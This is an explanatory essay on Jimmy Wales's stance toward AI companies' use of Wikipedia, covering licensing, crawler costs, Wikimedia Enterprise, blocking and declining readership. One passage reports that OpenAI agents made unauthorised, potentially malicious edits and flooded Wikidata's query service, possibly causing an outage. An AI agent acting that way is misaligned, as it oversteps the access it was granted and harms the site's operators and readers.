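# Jimmy Wales on AI companies' use of Wikipedia and the future of open knowledge

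## Wikipedia's free licence and how AI companies use the site

Jimmy Wales is an American and British internet entrepreneur who founded the online encyclopedia Wikipedia with Larry Sanger in 2001. Anyone may read and reuse its articles for free, and companies that build AI systems do so on a very large scale. Wales is glad that AI models learn from Wikipedia, but he wants the companies behind them to pay for the load their programs put on its servers. Whether these views are compatible depends on how Wikipedia works and what an AI company does with an article, because "using Wikipedia" covers several activities with different effects.

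### Wales, the Foundation and the volunteers

Wales does not decide what happens on Wikipedia, though a headline such as Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) can leave that impression. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit that Wales set up in 2003, runs the servers and raises the money but does not write the articles. In its terms of use, it describes what it provides as "the essential infrastructure and organizational framework" for the projects.

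Wales sits on the Foundation's board of trustees, which appoints the chief executive and approves the annual plan. In October 2025 the board had twelve members, according to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers write. The board appoints five of them, the volunteer community votes on six, and Wales holds the remaining seat. He has a say in Foundation policy only as one of twelve trustees, and his remarks in interviews do not commit anyone else. In a January 2026 interview with the Associated Press, carried by Newsday (2026), he said he was "personally" happy about AI training.

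Wales also does not speak for the people who write the encyclopedia. According to Newsday, some 250,000 volunteers edit its more than 65 million articles. They argue out disputes on public discussion pages, where Wales has the same rights as anybody else. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) describes one dispute he joined. In November 2025, Wales proposed a more neutral wording for the article "Gaza genocide", and on CNN he called the article one of the worst he had seen in a long time. Many editors were angry, as they had spent a lot of time weighing the evidence for it. One told him to show his homework and said Wales was "just an editor".

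The volunteers and the Foundation do not always agree either. In October 2025 the board disqualified two candidates for its community seats a few days before voting began, and protests and boycotts followed. The Foundation's statements about AI are therefore no better a guide to what editors think than Wales's are.

Most of the Wikimedia Foundation's money comes from about 8 million donors, most of them individuals. The Foundation spent roughly $208 million in 2026. Since 2022 it has also had some income from companies that pay for faster access to the content. An AI company that takes an article from Wikipedia's servers is using both the unpaid work of volunteers and the money of donors.

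### What the licence permits

The volunteers, not the Foundation, own the copyright in what they write. Wikipedia's copyright page warns companies that it is pointless to ask the Foundation for permission to reproduce an article, since the contributors have already given permission to everyone. The Foundation therefore cannot sell anyone the right to use the articles, including in "deals" with AI companies.

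Wikipedia's contributors license their text under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike (CC BY-SA). Wikipedia adopted this licence in 2009 and moved to the current version, 4.0, in June 2023. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that maintains the licence, announced the move in *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023). The licence lets anyone copy, share and adapt the text for any purpose, "including commercial purposes", as the Wikimedia Foundation's *License information* page puts it.

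Two conditions come with this freedom. Creative Commons' *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International*, a plain-language summary of the licence, sets them out:

- Attribution: whoever reuses the text must give appropriate credit, link to the licence and indicate any changes. For a Wikipedia article this is not much work. According to Wikipedia's page *Reusing Wikipedia content*, a link to the article is enough to credit its authors.
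- Share-alike: whoever publishes an adapted version must put it under the same licence or a compatible one. A company that translates an article and publishes the translation has to let others copy the translation too.

Contributors cannot revoke the permission as long as the reuser keeps to the terms. An editor who wrote an article in 2012, years before ChatGPT, cannot now withdraw that permission from AI companies in particular. The licence's conditions do not apply where copyright law already allows a use, and how far that exempts AI companies is in dispute.

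Neither of the licence's two conditions requires payment. But the licence covers the text and doesn't give anyone a right to use the Foundation's servers. A company may use the articles it has downloaded however it likes within the licence's terms, and the Foundation may still limit how fast it downloads more. Wales's position depends on this distinction, because without it a request for money would look like a breach of the promise that the text is free.

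### Four uses of an article

The best-known use is training language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A model starts as a huge set of numbers, which the company adjusts by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in a collection that includes a stored copy of Wikipedia. After training, the model runs without that copy, and whatever it picked up from an article is spread across numbers that also reflect everything else in the collection.

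An AI crawler is a program that collects text by requesting web pages in bulk, following links from one to the next. Companies may use that text in different ways, such as adding it to a training collection or building an index that a chatbot can search later.

A chatbot can also look things up while it is answering, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Rijo (2026) explains in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* that the chatbot searches the web, copies passages into its prompt next to the user's question, and builds a reply from them. The model therefore has the wording of those passages in its prompt as it writes, whereas any wording it was trained on was processed months earlier among billions of other sentences.

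Finally, search engines now show a generated summary above or among their results, so a user who expected links finds a paragraph that may already contain the answer.

These differences also matter in law. Rijo's article concerns a brief that the Foundation submitted on 29 October 2026 to a federal court in New York, where authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The Foundation argued that training was likely fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It took the opposite view of a chatbot that fetches pages and reproduces them in its answers. It also argued that copyright law should not treat the mere act of copying a web page as a "use" in the first place. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Sidney Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on 6 November. By the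 middle of that month, he had not yet taken up the question of fair use. The brief sets out the Foundation's position, which draws finer distinctions than Wales's remark that he is happy about training.

### Three routes to the content

A company can download all of Wikipedia for free. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page offers database dumps, which are complete copies of the public wikis that the Foundation updates every month, and other institutions host mirrors of them. The Foundation limits each internet address to three connections at a time so that one user does not crowd out the rest. The text comes as wikitext, the source code that editors type, so a company has to process it before it reads like an article.

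The second route is the public site, which includes the pages everyone reads and the MediaWiki API, an open interface that lets programs request an article or its history directly. Crawlers cause trouble on this route. The Foundation keeps copies of pages in caches, servers that can deliver them without involving the main data centres. People tend to read the same pages as one another, so a cache can often supply them. A crawler requests every address it finds, including pages that hardly anyone opens, so its requests are more likely to reach a main data centre. Requests cost much more to serve there, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025).

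The Foundation gave figures for this in July 2025 in *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides for the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. Bots made 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. These figures cover bots in general and do not separate out those of AI companies. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report that demand has grown since the beginning of 2024, especially for the 144 million images, videos and other files on Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's media library.

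Wikipedia's content is free to download, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that there is "really no excuse" for crawling the site instead. Convenience probably explains much of the crawling. A crawler built for the whole web treats Wikipedia like any other site, so its owner need not write special software for wikitext. The need for current content is a better excuse, because a monthly dump lacks the latest edits.

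Wikimedia Enterprise, the third route, meets both needs. This commercial service from the Foundation delivers the same articles in a form that software can use immediately. A free account gives access to regular snapshots and single articles. According to *AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, paying customers get daily snapshots, a live stream of revisions, far higher request limits and help from human staff. Those customers include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. They pay for speed, volume and reliability. The text remains under CC BY-SA, so a competitor may use all of it without paying. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation also throttles certain scrapers on the public site, which pushes companies towards the commercial service.

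### One fact, followed through

Wikipedia has an article on Paulina Lebl-Albala, a Serbian feminist, writer and literary critic. The article exists because of an effort to fill the encyclopedia's gap in coverage of women, according to a caption in Wilmot's essay. Suppose AI companies take only one fact from it, that Lebl-Albala was a literary critic.

One company downloads a dump and trains a model on it. The Foundation serves one large file, or none if the company uses a mirror, and has no further costs from the training, however often the company reuses its copy. Training doesn't itself replace visits to Wikipedia, but use of the model may do so later. If the model has retained the fact, which it may not have for such an obscure subject, a user can ask about Lebl-Albala and get an answer without anyone opening Wikipedia. That user will normally see no source. The model holds no record linking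 the fact to the article, and if it names Wikipedia, that attribution may be a guess.

A second company sends a crawler. Few people read about Lebl-Albala on a given day, so the page is probably not cached and the request goes to a main data centre. One such request costs almost nothing. The expense comes from the millions of requests that many companies send as they return to check for changes. Nobody has asked a question yet, so Wikipedia loses no human visits at this stage, and the crawler has no reader to show a source to.

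Now a student asks a chatbot what Lebl-Albala did for a living, and the chatbot looks it up. If it fetches the live page, the Foundation pays to serve another request. If it searches an index that its maker filled earlier, the Foundation already paid when the page was crawled. If the company subscribes to Enterprise, it has paid towards the delivery. In each case the student may well get her answer without opening the article. But this time the chatbot has the page's address and can show a link beside the sentence if the company that designed it chooses to.

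A search summary has much the same effect on visits to Wikipedia, and perhaps a worse one, because someone who searches for a name would otherwise have seen a list of links, probably with Wikipedia's near the top. The summary need not add any load on Wikipedia's servers, since the search engine draws on an index it would need anyway. A link to the source may well appear next to the summary, but the student can see where the fact came from and still have no reason to click.

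The licence has already settled most of the question of permission, but it leaves open who should pay for the requests that reach the data centres. The use that burdens the servers is different from the use that keeps readers away, so a company can pay its full share of the server costs while doing nothing about the lost readers. Wikipedia finds its donors and new editors among its readers, and it is unclear what will happen to it if they get their answers elsewhere. Credit is a separate issue, since a link credits the source whether or not anyone follows it, and what AI companies owe the volunteers whose sentences they use is also an open question.

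## Why Wales welcomes training but asks AI companies to pay

Wales told the Associated Press in January 2026 that he was happy about AI training because Wikipedia's text is "human curated". In the interview, which Newsday carried, he said he wouldn't want to use an AI that had learned only from X, Elon Musk's social network, and joked that it would be "a very angry AI". Even Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Musk launched in 2025, copies liberally from Wikipedia, The New York Times reported in July 2026. Wales was thinking of the people who use AI models, who presumably get better answers if the models have learned from text that other people have checked and argued over, and he did not claim that training brings Wikipedia readers or money.

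He is much less keen on what the models write. On 22 June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that newer models make things up less often, but that the problem was still "very, very bad", and that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly. TechCentral.ie published the interview as *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026). If AI wrote the articles, the text would no longer be human curated, and Wales would lose his reason for recommending it as training material.

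Many publishers object to training itself. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had illegally used millions of its articles to train chatbots that now compete with it (Wright, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*). Wales said in December 2025 that Wikipedia is "in a different position" from publishers because its text is freely licensed, according to the Signpost article *The "bigg" bosses* (Kolbe, Bri and HaeB, 2025). He therefore has to base his demand for money on something other than copyright.

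### The fair-share argument

Wales has made much the same case in several interviews. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text for free, companies included.
2. Serving the text costs money. "Hammering us with millions of requests costs real money," Wales told AFP in June 2026.
3. Crawlers cost more to serve than readers do. At a Reuters conference in December 2025, he said that AI bots go through the entire site, so Wikipedia needs more servers and more memory, in an interview that LexisNexis carried as *Wikipedia seeks more AI licensing deals similar to Google tie-up, co-founder says*.
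4. Donors did not give their money for this. They "aren't donating to subsidize Sam Altman", the head of OpenAI, he said in a Bloomberg interview, apparently from late 2025, which The Daily Dot quotes in *It's really not fair*.
5. Companies that use the servers heavily for profit should therefore pay. In January 2026 he told the Associated Press that they should "chip in and pay for your fair share of the cost".

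The conclusion also depends on the assumption that whoever causes an unusual cost should bear it. Few people would reject that, but it applies to every heavy user, including a university whose crawler costs as much per request as OpenAI's. Wales justifies charging OpenAI and not the university with the fourth premise, about what donors want, but he cites no survey of donors. He is probably right that few of them meant to help OpenAI, though they have always paid for some commercial reuse, since search engines drew on Wikipedia for years. Mueller and colleagues, who work for the Foundation, say that search engines sent readers to Wikipedia in return.

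*Mining the commons*, a 2026 article in the journal Internet Policy Review, takes the point about donors further, describing scrapers as Wikipedia's heaviest users and as offering "no social value like teachers or readers". Wales cannot agree that they offer no social value if he thinks AI models are better for having learned from Wikipedia. But his case for payment doesn't depend on this claim, because a useful product can still impose costs on somebody else.

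### What a crawler costs

The third premise is a factual claim, based on crawlers requesting many pages that are not in the Foundation's caches. When a core data centre has to supply such a page, the data centre nearest to the user stores a copy for the next reader. If the article is popular, the Foundation can then use the copy to serve thousands of later requests cheaply. An obscure article may have no other reader for weeks, in which case the Foundation has paid for an expensive request and used cache memory on a copy that goes unread.

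People's requests can be expensive too. During a big news event, editors keep changing an article that many people are reading, and each change makes the stored copies out of date, according to the Foundation's slides for the IETF. Still, people mostly read cached pages.

The Foundation published its main figures in April 2025. Mueller and colleagues reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because programs were collecting pictures from Wikimedia Commons for AI models. They illustrate the effect with Jimmy Carter's death in December 2024, when his English Wikipedia article had more than 2.8 million views in a day. The servers could handle that, but many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of the Foundation's internet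 connections were full and some readers had to wait for pages to load.

People caused that surge, but Mueller and colleagues blame the crawlers for using up the spare capacity that would normally have absorbed it. A site has to pay for enough capacity to handle its busiest hour, so steady crawling can cost money even when nothing goes wrong on an ordinary day.

According to the same post, bots account for 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. The Foundation's engineers noticed the imbalance during a move between systems, when they saw that only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran the JavaScript on a page, as a normal browser does.

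On these figures, a bot's page view was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to be expensive. Of every 1,000 page views, bots make 350 and people make 650. If 100 of those views are expensive, bots account for 65, or 18.6% of their own views, and people for 35, or 5.4% of theirs. The ratio is the same whatever number one assumes in place of 100. The estimate is rough because the expensive traffic also includes requests that aren't ordinary page views.

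HaeB, a volunteer editor who co-wrote the Signpost article, thinks the Foundation has made too much of these numbers. In a comment below the article, HaeB points out that bots already made about 27% of page views in December 2020, well before the AI boom, so an increase to 35% is "not exactly dramatic". Even polite crawlers would dominate the expensive traffic, since hardly anyone else reads the obscure pages. The Foundation also never said what the 65% figure had been in earlier years.

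These are good objections to the idea that AI companies created the imbalance, but they don't refute Wales's third premise, which is only that a crawler costs more to serve than a reader. The growth in media downloads is better evidence that AI has made the problem worse.

The New York Times reported in July 2026 that scraping accounts for nearly a third of the Foundation's "most intensive bandwidth demands". That is about half the older figure of 65%, but it does not show that crawling has declined, because the two figures measure different things. The older one concerns requests that reach the core data centres and includes bots of every kind. The newer one concerns the scrapers that the Foundation is trying to limit, and it measures bandwidth, the amount of data sent. One long video can use as much bandwidth as thousands of text articles.

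Neither figure is in dollars. Wales speaks of "a ton of money", but HaeB had seen no attempt to quantify the extra cost and would not be surprised if it were a tiny percentage of the Foundation's budget. Until the Foundation publishes an amount, nobody can say how large a fair share of the cost would be.

Other sites have this trouble too. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, found that bots were disrupting many but not all online heritage collections. Most operators noticed the bots only after they had begun to cause problems on their websites.

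### Whose crawlers they are

Wales usually names OpenAI when he complains about costs, but it is hard to tell who sends the requests. Giuseppe Lavagetto, one of the Foundation's engineers, described an "impersonators problem" in a 2025 talk that Kolbe and colleagues quote. Most of the traffic carrying the names of OpenAI's and Anthropic's crawlers came from many cloud providers rather than from the two companies. OpenAI says it respects robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists what crawlers may fetch. Some of the load that people blame on the famous companies may come from small start-ups, or from crawlers whose owners nobody can identify or bill.

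The clearest link between OpenAI and a particular disruption came out in October 2026 and involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, rather than ordinary crawlers. The Foundation said "rogue" OpenAI agents had visited millions of pages on its sites and made hundreds of thousands of queries, possibly causing a partial outage in May of the query service for Wikidata, its database of structured facts. The agents had also made unauthorised edits, some of them "potentially malicious", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). OpenAI said it appreciated the findings and was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity.

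### What companies buy from Wikimedia Enterprise

Wales wants the companies to become customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid service. Reuters called these contracts "licensing deals" in its headline, which is misleading because the Foundation has no copyright in the articles to license. Enterprise's website advertises "zero licensing fees". Customers pay for the feed, which Wales said the Foundation can also clean up a bit by filtering out recent vandalism.

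Google was one of Wikimedia Enterprise's first customers, in 2022. For Wikipedia's 25th birthday on 15 January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time. It also listed smaller firms such as the search engine Ecosia. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, and neither appears to have signed since. They could still be paying under unannounced agreements, because the Foundation had arranged some of these partnerships months before it announced them.

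*Mining the commons* incorrectly says that the Foundation turned to such deals only after Wales publicly urged Google, OpenAI and other companies to pay in November 2025. Google's contract predates that appeal by more than three years. Most of the other new partners had reached agreements with the Foundation over the preceding year, so his public complaints can't have done much to bring those deals about.

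Enterprise brought in $8.3 million last year, more than double the year before, according to The New York Times. The newspaper puts the Foundation's budget at $208.6 million, so the revenue would cover about 4% of it, or roughly one dollar for each of the eight million donors. That revenue also has to cover the cost of running Enterprise, which recently had its first full year of profit. Donors still pay for nearly everything, but if HaeB is right about how little the crawlers cost the Foundation, the paying companies may already cover more than that cost, and only those that crawl without a contract still owe something.

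Wikipedia's database dumps are free, which is why the programmer Simon Willison sees no excuse for crawling the site. The same fact can also be used against Wales. A company that trains its model on a dump costs the Foundation almost nothing, so by the fair-share argument it owes almost nothing. This objection defeats a general demand that AI companies pay for using Wikipedia. It doesn't excuse a company that crawls the site instead of using the dumps, because that company causes a cost it could easily have avoided.

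When the Foundation complained about media downloads in April 2025, however, it had offered no public dump of the files on Commons for over a decade, as HaeB pointed out below a reprint of the complaint. HaeB also found no paid feed for them at Enterprise, so someone who wanted the whole collection had no approved way to get it in bulk. Birgit Mueller of the Foundation replied that bots also scrape content that the dumps and Enterprise do provide, because the bots' owners prefer tools that work on any website. She thought a media dump might help researchers but would not necessarily stop the companies from scraping. Her colleague Jonathan Tweed said the Foundation was looking into responsible ways to supply the images.

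Charging for delivery is consistent with free content as long as people who don't pay can still get the content. They can get Wikipedia's text, but in 2025 it was less clear whether they could get its media. The Foundation's rules for bots, updated that April, limit media downloads to 25 megabits per second, or 270 gigabytes a day. At that speed, copying the 144 million files on Commons would take almost a year and a half, even if the average file were only one megabyte. HaeB worries about the "right to fork", the freedom to copy an entire project and continue it elsewhere if the Foundation goes astray. If a paid feed were the only practical way to make such a copy, the Foundation would in effect be charging for the content.

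### From shaming to blocking

At first Wales relied on shaming AI companies. When Reuters asked him about legal action in December 2025, he said he didn't know, but that Wikipedia's "soft power to just shame them" was probably quite strong. He said AI companies are full of engineers who love Wikipedia and would not like to work for a firm that was "stealing from babies or Wikipedia". When Bloomberg asked whether Wikipedia might sue, he answered "not yet".

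In both interviews he also brought up Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites and sells a tool for controlling AI crawlers. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had announced that the company would block these crawlers by default unless their owners paid. Wales said Wikipedia might consider using Cloudflare or doing something similar itself. He acknowledged that this would be difficult because Wikipedia is, in his words, "quite ideological" about free access to knowledge, and he promised to keep the generous free limits for researchers, nonprofits and open-source projects. In January 2026 he still said that Wikipedia wanted to work with AI companies rather than block them.

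That spring the Foundation began limiting automated scraping, and in June Wales told AFP that it was starting to block companies "who aren't behaving themselves", though he did not yet know how well this would work. The Foundation's engineers had already been blocking disruptive crawlers since at least 2025. The change seems to be that blocking is now an open policy, which Wales mentions alongside the request for payment.

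The New York Times reported in July 2026 that the Foundation could stop only about 30% of abusive requests, and gave a figure of 1.5 billion a day. About a billion requests a day still get through if that is the total, or 3.5 billion if it is the number stopped. Either way, a company that would rather not pay has a good chance of getting the pages it wants.

Blocking crawlers can also disrupt Wikipedia for human users. In 2025 a longtime editor reported broken images and map links, and Lavagetto found that a filter against a disruptive AI crawler had probably caused the problem. He apologised, but said the filter had been the only way to keep serving images to much of Asia and the Americas.

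Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objects more broadly to such measures. On 25 June 2026 she argued in Techdirt that automated access is one of the main benefits of an open internet. Journalists and researchers use it to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve old versions of websites. She concedes that AI bots can slow sites down or knock them offline, and that some sites cannot afford better equipment. She mainly criticises publishers who block crawlers for fear of losing advertising and licensing income.

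Wales's complaint is about load, so Noble's criticism applies less obviously to him. A speed limit still lets an archive copy every page slowly, and his exemptions for researchers and nonprofits would spare many of the people Noble wants to protect. But the exemptions work only if the Foundation can tell who is requesting pages. Many crawlers pose as ordinary readers or as another company's crawler, so its engineers sometimes have to use cruder filters, which can shut out an archive as easily as they shut out the editor.

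## Falling human visits and the risk to donations and volunteers

Crawlers are sending Wikipedia more and more requests, while fewer people are reading it. Wales told AFP in June 2026 that the fall in human traffic was "meaningful" but "not a disaster". In the interview, which TechCentral.ie published, AFP put the fall at 8% and explained that Wikipedia's business model does not directly rely on traffic because it is funded by donations. AFP quoted no reason from Wales himself, but its explanation is fair. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, so unlike a newspaper that relies on them, it does not immediately lose money when a reader stays away.

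Bernadette Meehan, a former American ambassador who became the Foundation's chief executive in January 2026, sounds more worried. "How do we keep this project alive?" she asked in an interview with The New York Times that July. She was referring to political attacks on Wikipedia as well as AI, but she did say that summaries above search results draw away potential visitors. She wants to reach younger people through TikTok and the gaming platform Roblox. When Smallbones (2026) interviewed her for The Signpost in March, in *Bernadette Meehan, new Wikimedia Foundation CEO*, she said that Wikipedia could end up "sidelined or replaced by systems that do not share our commitments" if its community did not decide how to work in a world dominated by AI.

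Wales and Meehan don't necessarily disagree, since he was judging the fall in visits so far and she was talking about where it might lead. Neither said how many donors or editors Wikipedia could lose.

### How far readership has fallen

As late as May 2025, Maryana Iskander, Meehan's predecessor at the Foundation, said that page views had not yet shown signs of decline, according to Axios' *Wikipedia weathers AI, political storms* (2025).

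That same month, traffic from Brazil rose sharply, and the extra visitors turned out to be bots built to look like people. Marshall Miller of the Foundation described the episode in an October 2025 blog post, *New User Trends on Wikipedia*. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, the Foundation changed its rules for telling people from bots and recounted. Human page views had seemed to be holding up, but the recount put them about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The revised figures cover all language editions and start in April 2025. Miller blamed AI answers in search engines, and also social media, but the fall in page views alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

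The recount may also have made the fall look larger than it was. The revised figures start in April 2025, so the 2024 figures presumably still rest on the older, looser rules. If those rules missed disguised bots in 2024, part of the 8% fall comes from bots that the Foundation has stopped counting as human. Small errors matter because there are so many bots. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, reports more than 88 billion bot views in 2025, and an average of 508 million human views a day over the past decade. If the filters missed one bot view for every twenty they caught, they would add 4.4 billion views to the human total, or over 2% of an average year's views.

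The New York Times reported the most recent figure in July 2026, for the English edition only. Human page views in late 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier. Both 8% figures are comparisons with 2024, so the second is not a further decline. The American presidential election in late 2024 probably brought the English edition more readers than usual.

The longer-term trend is less clear. In the personal essay *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, reports that page views have fallen by 9% since 2016, while the internet grew by 83%. If this figure is comparable with the Foundation's, nearly all of the fall came at the end of the decade. But estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, published in DataReportal's *Digital 2025*, show monthly visits falling by 22.7% between March 2022 and March 2025, before the recount. Visits can fall faster than page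 views if people open more pages per visit, and Similarweb may also be better or worse at spotting bots.

### What Google's summaries did to search visits

The best evidence that AI answers keep people away from Wikipedia concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google puts above its links. Americans began to see them by default in May 2024, but readers in the European Union did not until early 2025. About 40% of the English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while the German and French editions have most of their readers in Europe. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) therefore compares English articles with German or French articles on the same subjects, before and after May 2024.

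Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If fewer people look things up in summer, visits to both versions of an article fall, and a simple before-and-after comparison would lead researchers to attribute that drop to AI. The researchers instead measure the change in visits to each version and compare the two changes. They attribute any extra fall in visits to the English version to AI Overviews, which only its readers had.

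Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used monthly counts of search referrals, visits that begin with a click in a search engine, from December 2023 to December 2024. They matched 499,927 English articles with German ones and 530,873 with French ones. The Foundation does not publish counts below ten, so they kept only articles that had reached ten in both languages in each of the five months before the change. The average article in each group had this many search visits a month:

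| Articles | Before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, matched with German | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English, matched with French | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Most of the English fall was evidently unrelated to AI Overviews, because the German and French articles, which didn't have them, also lost more than a tenth of their search visits. The English articles kept 84.3% of their earlier visits and the German ones 89.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 94.5%, which corresponds to the 5.45% relative fall that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report. The French comparison gives a fall of 4.82%. Their statistical model produces the same results, with a margin of error that puts the fall between about 3% and 8% for the German comparison.

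All this assumes that, without AI Overviews, English visits would have moved in parallel with the others. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the summaries had arrived in March 2024 and found no significant effect, as they should if the assumption holds. But they had only five earlier months of data, so they could not see whether English and German readers normally differ in summer. In another test, the result held only if later departures from the parallel were no more than about 40% as large as the largest one before May, or 35% for French. A comparison with Japanese articles, which stops before Google brought the summaries to Japan in August 2024, gives a fall of 16.53%, about three times as large. It is fairly safe to conclude that AI Overviews reduced search visits, but the 5% figure is much less reliable.

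The effect on people who saw a summary was probably larger, because the 5% is an average that includes readers who saw none. Many readers of the English edition live outside the United States, and Google shows summaries for only some searches, about 18% according to recent outside audits.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that their result amounts to about 100 million fewer search visits to the English Wikipedia each month. They put Wikipedia's total at more than 130 billion page views a year, or nearly 11 billion a month, so the loss is roughly 1% of that total, or about 0.65% using Pew's higher average. These percentages compare visits with page views, however, and one visit can include several page views. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from readers moving from one article to another. If the lost visitors would have behaved like everyone else, each would have opened about 1.7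 pages, and the loss would be about 1.5% of the nearly 11 billion monthly page views.

That is too small to account for the 8% fall of 2025, and the timing doesn't match either. The 8% comes from comparing months in 2025 with the same months in 2024. Americans already had AI Overviews for most of those months in 2024, so the US launch had lowered the figures on both sides of the comparison. Google extended the summaries to more than 100 countries by early 2025, which may explain some of the later fall, but the study ends in December 2024. Chatbots and social media may also have contributed.

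Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports that Google disputes the study's use of search referrals as a measure. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan acknowledge that the counts combine Google with other search engines and do not show which searches produced a summary. More generally, Google maintains that total clicks from its search results to websites have held steady from year to year, according to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*. It also says that more of them are "quality clicks", after which the user does not immediately go back.

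A steady total doesn't help Wikipedia if other sites have gained what it lost. Reddit may be one of them, since another study cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found more comments in its communities after AI Overviews arrived. The argument about the quality of visits is more relevant, because a person who opens an article for a date of birth and leaves at once is probably less likely than most to donate or edit. If AI answers mainly replace such visits, Wikipedia loses less than the fall in page views suggests.

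### What ChatGPT did to views and edits

According to King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers*, researchers found no sign that use of Wikipedia as a whole fell after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. However, use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available than in those where it was not.

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, suspected that such totals hide differences between articles. They took 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020 and asked GPT-3.5, the model most ChatGPT users had in 2023, to write an encyclopedia article under each title. They scored each result on its similarity to the real article and split the articles at the median score. ChatGPT could presumably replace the more similar half more easily.

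In their first six months, the similar articles had about 29,000 fewer views a month than expected from the trend in the dissimilar ones. They also had about seven fewer edits a month, but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Lyu and colleagues found no significant effect on edits for articles older than ten months.

The 29,000 is a relative loss. Views of the similar articles hardly changed when ChatGPT appeared, while views of the dissimilar ones rose. Lyu and colleagues infer that the similar articles would have gained too without ChatGPT, which may be right. But GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so it must have done badly on later news, and a busy year for news could by itself have raised views of the dissimilar articles. GPT-3.5 is also out of date. Chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which makes them a better substitute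 for new articles.

### From readers to donors

The fear is that a decline in visits will lead to further decline. Fewer people would see the Foundation's appeals for money or learn that they can edit, so Wikipedia would have less money and fewer editors. Its articles would get worse, and so would the AI answers that draw on them.

The first step is already uncertain because one person can account for many page views. Someone who used to open ten articles a week and now opens nine still sees the donation appeal. An 8% fall in page views could mean that 8% of readers have left for good, or that nearly all of them remain but look up fewer things.

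There is no sign yet that donations have fallen, but the evidence is thin. Axios reported in May 2025 that the Foundation had broadened its donor base under Iskander. The Foundation's budget shows only what it plans to spend, and neither traffic study measures donations.

Suppose, for illustration, that 8 million donors give $25 each, for a total of $200 million, and that the number of gifts changes in proportion to visits. An 8% fall in visits would then mean 640,000 fewer gifts and $16 million less in donations, almost twice what the Foundation's paid service for companies brought in last year.

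Several things could soften the loss:

- Larger gifts: the remaining donors would make up the whole sum by giving about $27.17 instead of $25.
- Gifts that need no new visit: if half the money came from monthly donations and replies to emails, the immediate loss would be $8 million.
- The kind of visit lost: if the missing visitors were also only half as likely to give as the average reader, the loss would be $4 million.

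Monthly donors protect the Foundation only for a while, because those who stop giving have to be replaced and most donors presumably began as readers. So Meehan's interest in TikTok and Roblox makes sense. If teenagers never get into the habit of using Wikipedia, it loses no donations now but may lose some in twenty years.

Losing even the full $16 million would be painful but not a collapse, which fits Wales's "not a disaster". But if visits fell by 8% every year for five years, they would be down by about a third, and the annual loss would reach $68 million on the same assumptions. So far the figures show one clear drop and do not establish that it will continue.

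Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that losing 100 million visits a month would cost an ad-funded site between $11 million and $37 million a year. Wikipedia would not lose money directly in this way, so AFP was right that donations protect it, at least in the short run.

### From readers to editors

Wikipedia cannot replace lost editors as easily as lost money. Readers who notice a mistake in an article can correct it immediately, and some people start editing that way. If they get the same mistake from a chatbot, they may not know there is an article to correct.

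The New York Times reports that volunteers make 324 edits a minute, but this doesn't show whether the number of volunteers is rising or falling. Since very few readers ever edit, an 8% drop in page views doesn't necessarily mean an 8% drop in new editors. The effect depends on which readers stop visiting, and those who check sources and follow links may be the least likely to accept a summary instead.

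Lyu and colleagues warn that editors may react more slowly than readers, so their weak result for edits is only mildly reassuring. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that volunteers are more willing to write and maintain articles when they have a larger audience. If so, losing readers could discourage current editors as well as keeping new ones away.

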